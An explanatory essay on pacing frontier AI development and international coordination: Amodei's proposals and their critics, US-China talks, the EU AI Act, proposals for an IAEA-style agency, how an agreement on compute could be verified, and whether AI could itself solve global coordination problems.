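In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei defends such steps partly by describing a "race to the top" in which good practices at one company spread to the rest. When someone joins Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then often take more interest in it. He admits that the method works best for a leading company and that staying ahead speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic therefore draws others into two races, one towards safer practices and one towards superintelligence,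 and that the practices are still woefully inadequate.

A unilateral delay can still be useful because it shows that a company can write down a safety standard, decide that it has not met it, and hold back a valuable project. But if forecasts of two or three days are roughly right, no single company can gain much time this way, as one would expect from the mutual-restraint problem.

### Asking for joint restraint

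In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that the letter asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The letter left open when or how much to slow down. The signatories' employers could not easily have arranged a slowdown themselves, because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.

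Amodei took up the phrase in September with a three-step plan. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably, and a White House accord on AI has since recommended similar access for evaluators across the industry.

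In November Amodei proposed five elements for an American law: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and government power to block training or release when the risk is unacceptable. At first, the speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Lifland projects that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. The projection assumes the rule takes effect in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days. Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, which is roughly three to six times the delay Gould and Bostock estimate.

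Other proposals would slow progress more. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting the share of a company's computing power (or "compute") that can go toward making models more capable. The company could use the rest to serve customers or do safety research. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster, by about a year. They think a year is probably still too short, and would use it to negotiate a more durable agreement.

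Critics distrust the companies' motives. Amodei acknowledged in September that critics had accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", or shaping the rules to suit the industry, because it supported regulation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can make AI more dangerous but doubts that the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when it called for everyone to slow down.

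A speed limit could protect whoever is ahead when it begins. It would also burden the leaders most at first, since only companies with frontier models would have to wait. Amodei has asked for some rules that don't fit the accusation well. Mowshowitz quotes him as wanting states to stay free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to stay liable for harm even when they have complied with the new law. A proposal can also be right even if it helps its author, and the sensible response to a conflict of interest is to have someone else write and enforce the rules.

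### Chips and the size of the lead

Since October 2022 the American government has limited China's access to the best AI chips and to the equipment for making them. Chinese companies got around some of these limits by renting chips in other countries' data centres. Amodei wants Congress to pass three more bills on chip controls, which Mowshowitz also supports.

Even with the controls, the American lead has been short. In January 2025, four months after OpenAI released the first version of o1, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched o1 on tests of mathematics and programming. Amodei estimated in November that the lead is still rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Such comparisons are imprecise because test scores can overstate the ability of a model trained to do well on them, and companies often have stronger models that they have not released.

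The gap is small partly because companies that are behind can copy the leaders. They can train a model on a better model's answers, which is called distillation, or steal the better model itself. American advances therefore reach Chinese companies some months later.

The race model captures the argument over chip controls fairly well. A leader can maintain a safety level of *Δ*/*e*, so controls raise safety by widening the lead *Δ* and lower it by increasing the enmity *e*. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.6. If controls raise the lead to 0.4 but the enmity to 0.8, safety falls to 0.5. If enmity rises only to 0.6, safety improves to 0.67. Supporters and opponents of the controls disagree mainly about which case is closer to the truth. The calculation also assumes that the leader spends its extra time on safety, which the export rules do not require.

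Chips are also what China most wants to bargain over. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Washington has kept them out of its AI talks with Beijing. Excluding them preserves the American advantage but leaves China with less to gain from an agreement.

### What China's government has said

China's government has acknowledged that AI could be very dangerous, although the usual argument against slowing down in the West is that China will not slow down too. In November 2023 the government signed a declaration that AI might cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" (quoted in Natorski). Since August 2023 it has also required Chinese companies to put any chatbot that could influence public opinion through a security assessment before offering it to the public.

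Signing a declaration is easy, and it could encourage American restraint while Chinese companies catch up. The 2023 rules bind companies, but they mainly govern what a chatbot may say, not how to keep control of a very powerful system. A rule that stopped a Chinese company from building something profitable but dangerous would be better evidence. Still, the Communist Party has little reason to want machines it can't control. If both governments fear losing control of AI more than they want to develop it first, their situation resembles the easier of the two arms races described in the section on Einstein, in which each state would disarm if it were confident that the other had.

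### Talks between Washington and Beijing

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was not legally binding, and neither country had been planning to give AI that control, but it showed that the two countries could agree on a rule about AI.

Formal talks on AI between China and the United States resumed in September 2026. China's commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), said the first took place within the two countries' trade negotiations. Later that month, during Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to hold a continuing dialogue on risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives November as the date of the next round. They also agreed to speed up work on communication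 between their armed forces in a crisis, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports. They could not agree on what to call the technology. The Chinese announcement uses "AI" where the American one uses "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

Such a channel is useful because AI incidents are easy to misread. If a runaway Chinese agent attacked an American power company, officials in Washington might take it for a deliberate act of war, and a prompt warning from Beijing could prevent retaliation. Both governments benefit from the channel without giving anything up, so it needs little enforcement. But neither government has said publicly who will staff it or what happens after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds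 Remain Unclear* (2026). A government might also hesitate to report an incident that revealed how advanced its models were.

The next step would be harder. Scott Bessent, the American Treasury secretary, said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump said in September he was reluctant to introduce new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Gilad Abiri's article in the Chinese magazine Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), argues that the two sides should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That would be the first agenda item to limit what either country's companies may do.

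### Summits, the United Nations and the European Union

Other governments have produced many documents on AI. According to Natorski, a UN advisory body counted hundreds of guides, frameworks and sets of principles but found no comprehensive global framework. Seven rich countries belonged to all of the prominent international initiatives that the body examined, while more than a hundred countries belonged to none.

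Britain held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration on catastrophic harm from AI. The declaration was not binding, but it had some practical results. Britain and the United States set up government institutes to test models, and other countries followed. At the next summit, in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for handling severe risks. Later summits gave safety less attention. The United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration at Paris in February 2025, and the New Delhi summit a year later focused on spreading the benefits of AI.

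In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance open to all UN members. The panel summarizes evidence, much as the UN's climate panel does, and can't tell governments what to do. Neither body deals with military AI. An American official told the UN that his country rejected any centralized international control of AI, and in February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the panel's members over American objections. The panel could eventually matter, because the ozone treaty's scientific panels helped governments tighten limits they had already agreed on.

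China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with its headquarters probably in Shanghai. He warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. Chinese officials presented the organization mainly as a way to share technology with developing countries and to coordinate rules. The proposal did not include limits on frontier models. The plan appeals to countries that the other initiatives leave out, and it gives China a way to build influence, much as vaccines did.

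The European Union's AI Act binds anyone who offers a model in the EU, wherever they are based, so an American developer has to assess and reduce serious risks if it wants European customers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

The EU's AI Act works rather like the rule that let ports turn away oil tankers without separate ballast tanks. Because foreign companies want access to its large market, Europe can influence them without their governments' consent. But port inspectors can examine a whole ship, whereas much of the danger from frontier AI may arise inside a company before it sells anything. A developer can also keep a model out of Europe and still use it at home. The Act doesn't apply to military uses, and it has less influence over Chinese companies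 that sell mainly in China.

The Council of Europe, a 46-state organization separate from the EU, opened the first binding AI treaty for signature in 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU signed it, but China is not a party. The treaty protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It does not cover national defence or limit how capable a model may be.

These arrangements have made governments better informed and given some of them a way to test models, but none requires the United States or China to refrain from building anything.

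### An atomic agency for AI

In May 2023 OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for the most powerful AI. The agency would inspect any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. Many similar proposals followed, and Natorski cites a survey that found 47 proposals for international AI institutions, with tasks ranging from building scientific consensus to enforcing restrictions. Some follow the model of the UN's climate panel, while others follow that of CERN and would have countries do the most dangerous research jointly.

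The IAEA is much weaker than the authority the Baruch Plan would have created. It owns no mines or reactors. Under the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons let IAEA inspectors account for their nuclear material in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. If inspectors find a violation, the agency reports it to the UN Security Council, where five nuclear powers hold vetoes. North Korea expelled the inspectors twice and developed nuclear weapons.

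An AI agency could offer a similar bargain, giving countries access to powerful models if they agree not to train rival ones. This might stop frontier AI from spreading to more countries, but it would do little to restrain the United States and China, which already lead. The non-proliferation treaty lets the five recognized nuclear powers keep their weapons, and the IAEA inspects little of what they do. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their arsenals through separate treaties with each other. An agency that inspected American and Chinese laboratories would therefore need more access to the leading powers than the IAEA has ever had.

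Another difficulty is that international controls take years to establish. The IAEA opened 12 years after Hiroshima, and the non-proliferation treaty took effect 13 years after that. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another of his kind. Einstein made the same complaint in 1921, when he said that political organization lagged behind invention.

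### Treaty, coalition or national rules

People who put a treaty first argue that nothing else can provide enough time for safety work. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China. If the work takes five years and the lead is one, the United States needs China's agreement to get the other four. The AI Futures Project would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing.

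Amodei thinks a pause is infeasible and undesirable, because it would delay great benefits and might let an authoritarian state build powerful AI first. Whether a treaty is essential depends largely on how long it takes to make AI safe. If Amodei is right that careful work within the existing lead can make the risks very small, a treaty is helpful but not essential. If Lifland is right, relying on the lead means building the system before anyone knows how to control it. A country that pauses first also makes a concession before the other side has promised anything, although it can end a pause much faster than it can rebuild a destroyed arsenal.

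The argument for forming a coalition first is that allies can agree more easily, and that a strong lead would give them time to be careful and leverage in negotiations. Amodei wants democratic countries to coordinate and keep the chip controls while seeking an understanding with China, though he says the steps need not happen strictly in order. In the race model, merging several teams into one reduces the danger in most cases. But the American monopoly on the atomic bomb did not produce an agreement. China may likewise refuse to negotiate until it has caught up, and a coalition that believes it is winning may lose interest in negotiating.

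A country can adopt national rules without other countries' consent, though it may then fall behind them. Lifland and colleagues argue that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and less advanced methods to steal. In a hypothetical case, the United States leads by nine months and then halves its rate of progress. If China kept its full speed, it would catch up in a year and a half. If half of China's progress came from copying American work, its speed would fall by a quarter, and catching up would take three years.

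That is still a limited period, and no one has measured how much of China's progress depends on copying. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. That advantage provides less support for the many years that Lifland thinks necessary.

The three approaches conflict less than they seem to. A government can't credibly promise to limit its companies' research if it has no legal power to do so, and it can't report accurately on laboratories that its officials aren't allowed to enter. National rules would give it that power and access. Those rules could start before a treaty, which would then have to settle only whether both countries keep them. The main conflict is over chips, because China would probably ask a coalition to relax the controls that protect its lead.

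## How an agreement on AI could be checked

Seismographs can detect a nuclear test even if the country responsible denies it, but training an AI model gives off no comparable signal. The chips that train a dangerous model can also run a harmless one. Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that inspectors at a data centre would find no physical trace that distinguishes permitted calculations from forbidden ones.

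### What leaves a trace

Governments could limit the computing power used to train a model, what the model can do, how people use it, or the research behind it. Computing power is the easiest to detect, because a large training run needs thousands of specialized chips, a lot of electricity and heavy cooling equipment. A model's abilities have to be found by testing, and a model that fails a test may still have the ability. Outsiders can try a public chatbot but can't see how a company uses a model internally. Research may need only a few people and a few chips, which would make it hard to detect.

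Most proposals therefore start with computing power. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research. The institute wants to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the task into four checks. Inspectors must confirm that a developer did the work it declared, that this work obeyed the rules, that no undeclared work took place in known data centres, and that no undeclared data centres exist. A cheat will exploit the weakest check, so excellent monitoring of known data centres is of little use if a country can hide a large one.

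### How many chips a training run needs

Take a training run of 10²⁶ operations, where an operation is one addition or multiplication. This is ten times the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and large training runs typically achieve around 40 percent of the maximum. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, one chip therefore does

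10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 million ≈ 3.5 × 10²¹ operations,

and the whole run needs 10²⁶ ÷ (3.5 × 10²¹), or about 29,000 chips.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) uses a figure of about 150 megawatts for 100,000 H100s with their servers and network, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, the run would draw about 43 megawatts, as much as 35,000 American homes use.

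| Operations in the run | H100s needed for 100 days | Power (megawatts) | Visibility from orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 290 | 0.4 | Looks like an ordinary building |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 4 | Easy to miss |
| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 43 | Visible unless disguised |
| 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 430 | Very hard to disguise |

Published proposals would ban training above limits from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a range that covers every row of the table. A cheat could spread the 10²⁶ run over 300 days and need fewer than 10,000 chips. Newer chips do more computation per watt, so they would make every run in the table less visible.

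### Keeping track of chips

A registry would give every advanced chip an identity number and record its owner and location from the factory onwards. This is practical because few companies can make the chips. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all the advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that inspectors could reliably track new chips from these few factories.

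Chips already in use are harder to trace. The research group Epoch AI counted 20.2 million AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest but still wouldn't know who owned around a million chips. These probably have many different owners, but a million chips would be enough for three runs of 10²⁷ operations at once.

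Regulators could also check a chip's location remotely. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within a thousandth of a second of the number being sent, the chip must be within 150 kilometres of the server. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer without copying or moving the key to another device.

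Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates the readiness of 20 methods and considers both registries and simple location checks possible in the near term. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that location checks have significant shortcomings and would work best as leads for physical inspections.

A chip registry would require countries to give up little secrecy. It would show who has the chips and where, but not what the chips are being used to compute. A rival could use the locations to aim its missiles, but Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

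### Finding hidden data centres

Countries can already use satellites to look for large data centres without anyone's permission, so they don't have to reveal any secrets to do it. Cooling equipment is the main clue. A site with 10,000 H100s gives off about 10 megawatts of heat and usually needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on such a small building. A site with 1,000 chips can use chillers like those on hospitals and hotels. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

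Koopmanschap and Barten describe a trial in which software searched satellite images and found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample, but none of the smaller ones. Electricity records could help, but the utility has to hand them over, and cryptocurrency mines and some factories use power as steadily as data centres do. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a government tried hard to hide it.

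Teague and colleagues examined whether a country could hide 100,000 H100 chips on the seabed. Power and cooling would be manageable, and heat sensors would probably miss the site unless the water was shallow and calm. The main obstacle would be repairs. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted training 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours, and technicians often have to fix such faults by hand. Construction would attract attention because only 20 to 30 ships worldwide can lay the power cables. A country that wanted to cheat would more likely build underground or disguise the site as a factory.

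### Inspectors and witnesses

Inspectors can count chips, check serial numbers, install cameras and make surprise visits, all with existing technology. They can most easily confirm that a data centre is switched off, so a complete halt would be simpler to verify than a rule that allowed some kinds of training. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical access can often substitute for technical tools that don't exist yet.

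Such access also puts the most secrets at risk. An AI inspector who copies a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, has obtained the model itself, whereas an arms inspector doesn't obtain a warhead by counting a rival's. Governments have refused inspections to protect much smaller secrets. The United States, for example, rejected a proposed way of verifying the ban on biological weapons because of concern for proprietary information, according to Wasil and colleagues.

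People who work on a secret project can also report it. Suppose 200 people know about a violation and each has a 1 percent chance of telling an outsider. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them tells is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. With ten people it is about 10 percent, and a government that threatened their families could lower the chance further. Baker and colleagues think that whistleblower programmes, interviews and ordinary intelligence work could start with little preparation, but that nobody knows how effective they would be.

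### Chips that report or limit their own use

The H100 chip already contains counters that record how many operations it performs. But engineers designed these counters to help find faults, and an owner could tamper with them through the chip's built-in software.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a more secure system, with a tamper-proof case around each AI chip and a second processor that monitors what the chip does. The second processor could report the total computing power used in training or block a training run that exceeded the agreed limit. Under a related proposal, each chip would need a regularly renewed electronic licence and would slow to 1 percent of its normal speed if the licence expired.

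These designs would prove much more than a registry would, but they aren't ready. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such features, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. If the companies started now, they would reach that point between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

A determined government could open its own chips in a specialized laboratory and disable the controls. Ansari thinks this matters less than it seems, because altering thousands of chips one at a time would be impractical and inspectors could look for damage. Sabotage at the factory would be more serious, since it could affect every chip in a production run. China would have particular reason to worry about this if the chips were American designs, and would be unlikely to accept an off switch that the US government controlled.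 One answer is to require several governments to approve each licence, but nobody has worked out the details.

### Checking a training run without seeing the model

Inspectors could check how a model was trained without seeing its weights. During training, the developer regularly saves a copy of the weights and gives the inspectors a hash of each copy, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file but doesn't reveal its contents. Later, the inspectors pick a stretch of the training at random, and the developer loads the saved weights and training data for that stretch into a small computing cluster that both sides guard. The cluster repeats that part of the training, checks the result against the next hash, and releases only a pass or fail.

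The inspectors can check a random sample of records instead of repeating everything. If a share *p* of the records is false and they check *k* records, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*. With 3,200 checks, they have a 96 percent chance of catching a developer who falsified one record in a thousand. If only one record in a million is false, the chance is 0.3 percent, so random checks work much better against large violations than small ones.

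The work can be hard to repeat exactly, because chips that do many calculations at once may round slightly differently each time. A cheat could blame these differences for a mismatch or hide messages in them. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) concludes that modern software can reproduce a finished model's answers exactly if inspectors know the relevant settings. That helps inspectors check which model a company is running, but checking training is a separate problem.

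Both sides also have to trust the equipment that collects the records. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a device that would sit on the cables between a data centre and the outside world and hash all the traffic. An optical splitter would give the developer a copy of each message the device sent to the inspectors, so the developer could confirm that only hashes were leaving. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The device would not stop secret training inside the building, but it would make the results hard to send out. Guards would still have to stop anyone from carrying them out on a drive.

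To rule out secret training inside a known data centre, inspectors could use power meters and other sensors to compare the work the developer declared with the total the chips could have done. By the earlier estimate, 100,000 H100s can do about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. If inspectors can account for these only to within 5 percent, the developer could still hide a run of 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU's threshold.

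Zero-knowledge proofs may eventually replace some of this repetition. They let a developer convince an auditor that a calculation is correct without revealing the private data in it. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) uses one to show that a model with secret weights achieves a claimed score on text the auditor has seen. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) notes that the work needed for this kind of proof does not depend on how long the training took, whereas proofs that cover every training step require a great deal of computation. However, a proof about one model does not rule out that the developer has a better one elsewhere.

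Engineers are starting to test some of these tools. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI*, published in the summer of 2026, describes the hardware firm's own pilot on a single rack of chips, which is far smaller than a data centre with 100,000 chips. It also describes a testbed at the start-up Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the failures as well as the successes. Baker and colleagues judged in 2025 that cheats could probably get around the technical methods until research advanced substantially.

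Researchers in both leading countries are interested in how to check an AI agreement. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes that cryptography can already prove to outsiders that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026), a paper with Chinese and Western co-authors, called for more research and testing to find arrangements both governments could accept. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that the two governments use their new AI dialogue to prepare verification measures. Like the Geneva experts of 1958, these researchers are working out how to check an agreement that their governments have not decided to make.

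### Better algorithms, copied models and small experiments

Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computing power. If the amount needed fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations today would take a twenty-seventh of that in three years. The number of H100s needed would drop from 290,000 to about 10,700, close to the size at which data centres begin to go undetected by satellite.

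Governments could keep lowering the limit, but the checks would then cover far more people. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would already require monitoring of clusters as small as 16 H100s. Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement can hold back a given capability indefinitely. They would use verification to watch the most advanced models, so that governments could understand new dangers and build defences before the capability spread. This is a good reason to have an agreement even if it eventually stops working, provided somebody builds the defences in the meantime.

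A developer can also divide a training run among many sites. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) across several continents over ordinary internet connections, though frontier models are much larger. Dividing the work hides it from satellites more effectively than from a chip registry, because the developer still needs the chips. A limit on training also doesn't cover improvements made afterwards, since a model can often do better on hard problems by using more computing power to answer them.

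Copying is harder to control. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Developers could encrypt the weights so that only approved chips could read them, and anyone serving millions of users would still need a large data centre. Neither constraint would stop a small group from running a model whose weights are already public.

Small experiments may be the hardest to police. A few researchers can test a new training method on a few chips, and that method may later make a forbidden model much cheaper to build. Governments could interview researchers or monitor where they work, but this would intrude on much harmless science and would probably still miss a small secret team.

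### What could be checked, and when

Governments could soon verify a halt at declared data centres, a limit on the number of chips at each site, and a ban on building very large new data centres. Inspectors and satellites can do this work now, if both countries let the inspectors in. A registry of new chips could follow fairly quickly because few factories make them, although Chinese factories would also have to take part.

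Rules that allow some training and forbid the rest need several more years of development. So do checks that a company is running the same model it submitted for safety tests, at least if they have to withstand a hostile government. To limit capabilities, the two sides must also agree on tests that reliably find the dangerous ones. A ban on small-scale research, or on keeping a copy of a model, may never be verifiable with much confidence.

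Even good checks might give little warning. Unlike a country that has to dig new missile silos, a government that expelled AI inspectors would already have its chips and could start training the same day. A training run that takes 100 days on 29,000 chips would take about 10 days on 290,000, if the work divided perfectly. Limiting how many chips each country holds would therefore give other countries more time to respond than limiting how it uses them.

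## Whether AI could solve the problems, or the bargaining, itself

Einstein thought that nations had to organize themselves better before technology could make them safe. AI might reverse that order. It might find solutions so cheap that nobody needs an agreement, help governments reach agreements they can't reach now, or make one country so strong that the others have to accept its terms.

### A bet on invention

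In 2024 an interviewer asked Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, whether the world could power AI and still meet its climate goals. According to ITPro's *We're not going to hit the climate goals anyway*, Schmidt expected the world to miss them in any case "because we're not organized to do it", and he would "rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it". Since he expected the goals to be missed either way, he was choosing between betting on AI and restricting it, though people sometimes retell this as a choice between AI and climate targets.

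Schmidt's reason for pessimism resembles Einstein's 1931 complaint that organization had failed to keep up with invention. But Einstein wanted better organization, whereas Schmidt hoped that invention would make up for bad organization. In *Eric Schmidt’s Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change*, the psychologist Gary Marcus notes that Schmidt has a large stake in AI companies and asks whether AI is valuable enough to society to justify the bet.

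The bet on AI has some basis. In the ten-state example, every state built a clean plant without a treaty once the plant cost less than the benefit to that state. Solar panels have already passed that point for new power stations in much of the world. If AI made coal-free steel cheaper than ordinary steel, steelmakers would switch even if their governments had signed no agreement.

For some technologies, though, the cost would have to fall a great deal before any country would act alone. Suppose that a tonne of carbon dioxide does $200 of damage worldwide and that the country with most at stake bears a tenth of it. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air currently cost several hundred dollars a tonne to run. If AI cut the cost to $100, removing a tonne would save the world more than it cost, but even the country with most at stake would spend $100 to save itself $20. That country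 would benefit from paying alone only if the cost fell below $20. Between $20 and $200, the machines would be worth using, but governments would still need an agreement to pay for them.

Lower costs help even less with problems of mutual restraint. If a government keeps nuclear weapons because it fears its rival, making disarmament cheaper won't persuade it to give them up.

### Proofs and drugs

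Mathematics shows what AI can do when people need only knowledge. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), an analysis by djbinder on the forum LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most discussed open problems as resolved in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. In October OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption about how long computers need to solve certain logic problems. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow explained in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the result came with a proof that software can check. A mathematician in Beijing can therefore check it without trusting OpenAI or the American government. No state had to consent to the proof, help pay for it or limit its own actions.

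A drug found with AI still has to be tested in people, which takes years. Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, a treatment for a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. The company took about 18 months to get from a promising protein target to a candidate molecule, and first gave the drug to a volunteer in 2021. A 12-week trial in 71 Chinese patients had encouraging results but was too small to be conclusive. In September 2026 Insilico announced that it had dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large final trial before approval. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well, which would bring the total time for testing in people to about eight years.

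In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the pace of that transformation will depend on how fast people and organizations change. They use the gap between discovering drugs and testing them as an example. Their argument builds on *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay in which Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet.

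Kapoor and his co-authors disagree both with people who expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle and with people who treat today's institutions as fixed. They think the analysis should start with finding the bottleneck. For drugs, the next step would be to ask whether computer simulations could replace some tests, or whether regulators could work differently.

Amodei gave an optimistic answer in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He argued that clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect any benefit. Doubling a drug's effect cuts the number of patients needed to about a quarter, which supports his argument. The COVID-19 vaccines, which worked very well, got through their trials in months. But making a drug more effective doesn't shorten the wait for side effects that take years to appear.

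These delays have little to do with Einstein's claim, because even a world government would have to test rentosertib before doctors could prescribe it. Only obstacles between countries are relevant to whether international agreement has to come first.

| Problem | What AI might supply | Obstacles within countries | Obstacles between countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung disease | A better drug | Trials, approval, price | Few |
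| Polio | A one-dose vaccine | Armed groups, distrust, weak clinics | Paying for campaigns in poor countries |
| A new pandemic | A vaccine design within days | Factories, clinics, distrust | Export bans, sharing of samples and doses |
| Climate change | Cheaper steel, cement and batteries | Old coal plants, slow grid connections | Tariffs, paying for carbon removal |
| Dangerous AI | Better safety methods | Weak laws and oversight | Restraint by every capable country |

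Kapoor and colleagues' argument is therefore closer to Einstein's 1931 article, in which he blamed poor organization for hunger as well as war, than to his 1947 letter. It is a good reason to doubt that AI will solve global problems quickly, but the division of the world into states causes only part of the delay.

### The Habermas Machine

Where states do need an agreement, AI might help them find one. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested an AI mediator on more than 5,000 people in Britain. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would agree if they could deliberate under ideal conditions.

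Groups of about five volunteers discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each member privately wrote a paragraph giving their opinion. One language model drafted 16 possible group statements, and a second predicted how each member would rank them. The system counted these predicted rankings as votes and selected the winner. It repeated this to produce several statements, which the members ranked themselves. They then criticized their favourite, and the system used the criticisms to write revised statements.

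In 75 other groups, one extra member, chosen at random, acted as the human mediator, with some training and a promised bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56 percent of the time. The human mediators were not professionals, so this is a modest standard to beat. The machine had a bigger advantage in speed, taking seconds rather than minutes.

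The discussions also changed some opinions. Tessler and his co-authors measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side of a question. The gap grew by about eight percentage points on average. That is roughly equivalent to one person switching sides in every five discussions, since one switch in a group of five moves the gap by 40 points. Groups whose members only read one another's opinions did not converge. But groups converged similarly when they preferred the human mediator's statement, which suggests that working on a common text may matter more than having an AI write it.

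The machine's statements reflected minority views as well as the majority's. Minorities made up 29 percent of the divided groups on average and had about that much influence on the first statements, rising to 36 percent after the criticisms. In a separate test with 200 people chosen to represent the British population, opinions across the groups moved in a common direction on five of nine questions. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country, for example, rose from 39 to 51 percent. Opinions did not move on Brexit, which is probably the question that most resembles a dispute between hostile governments.

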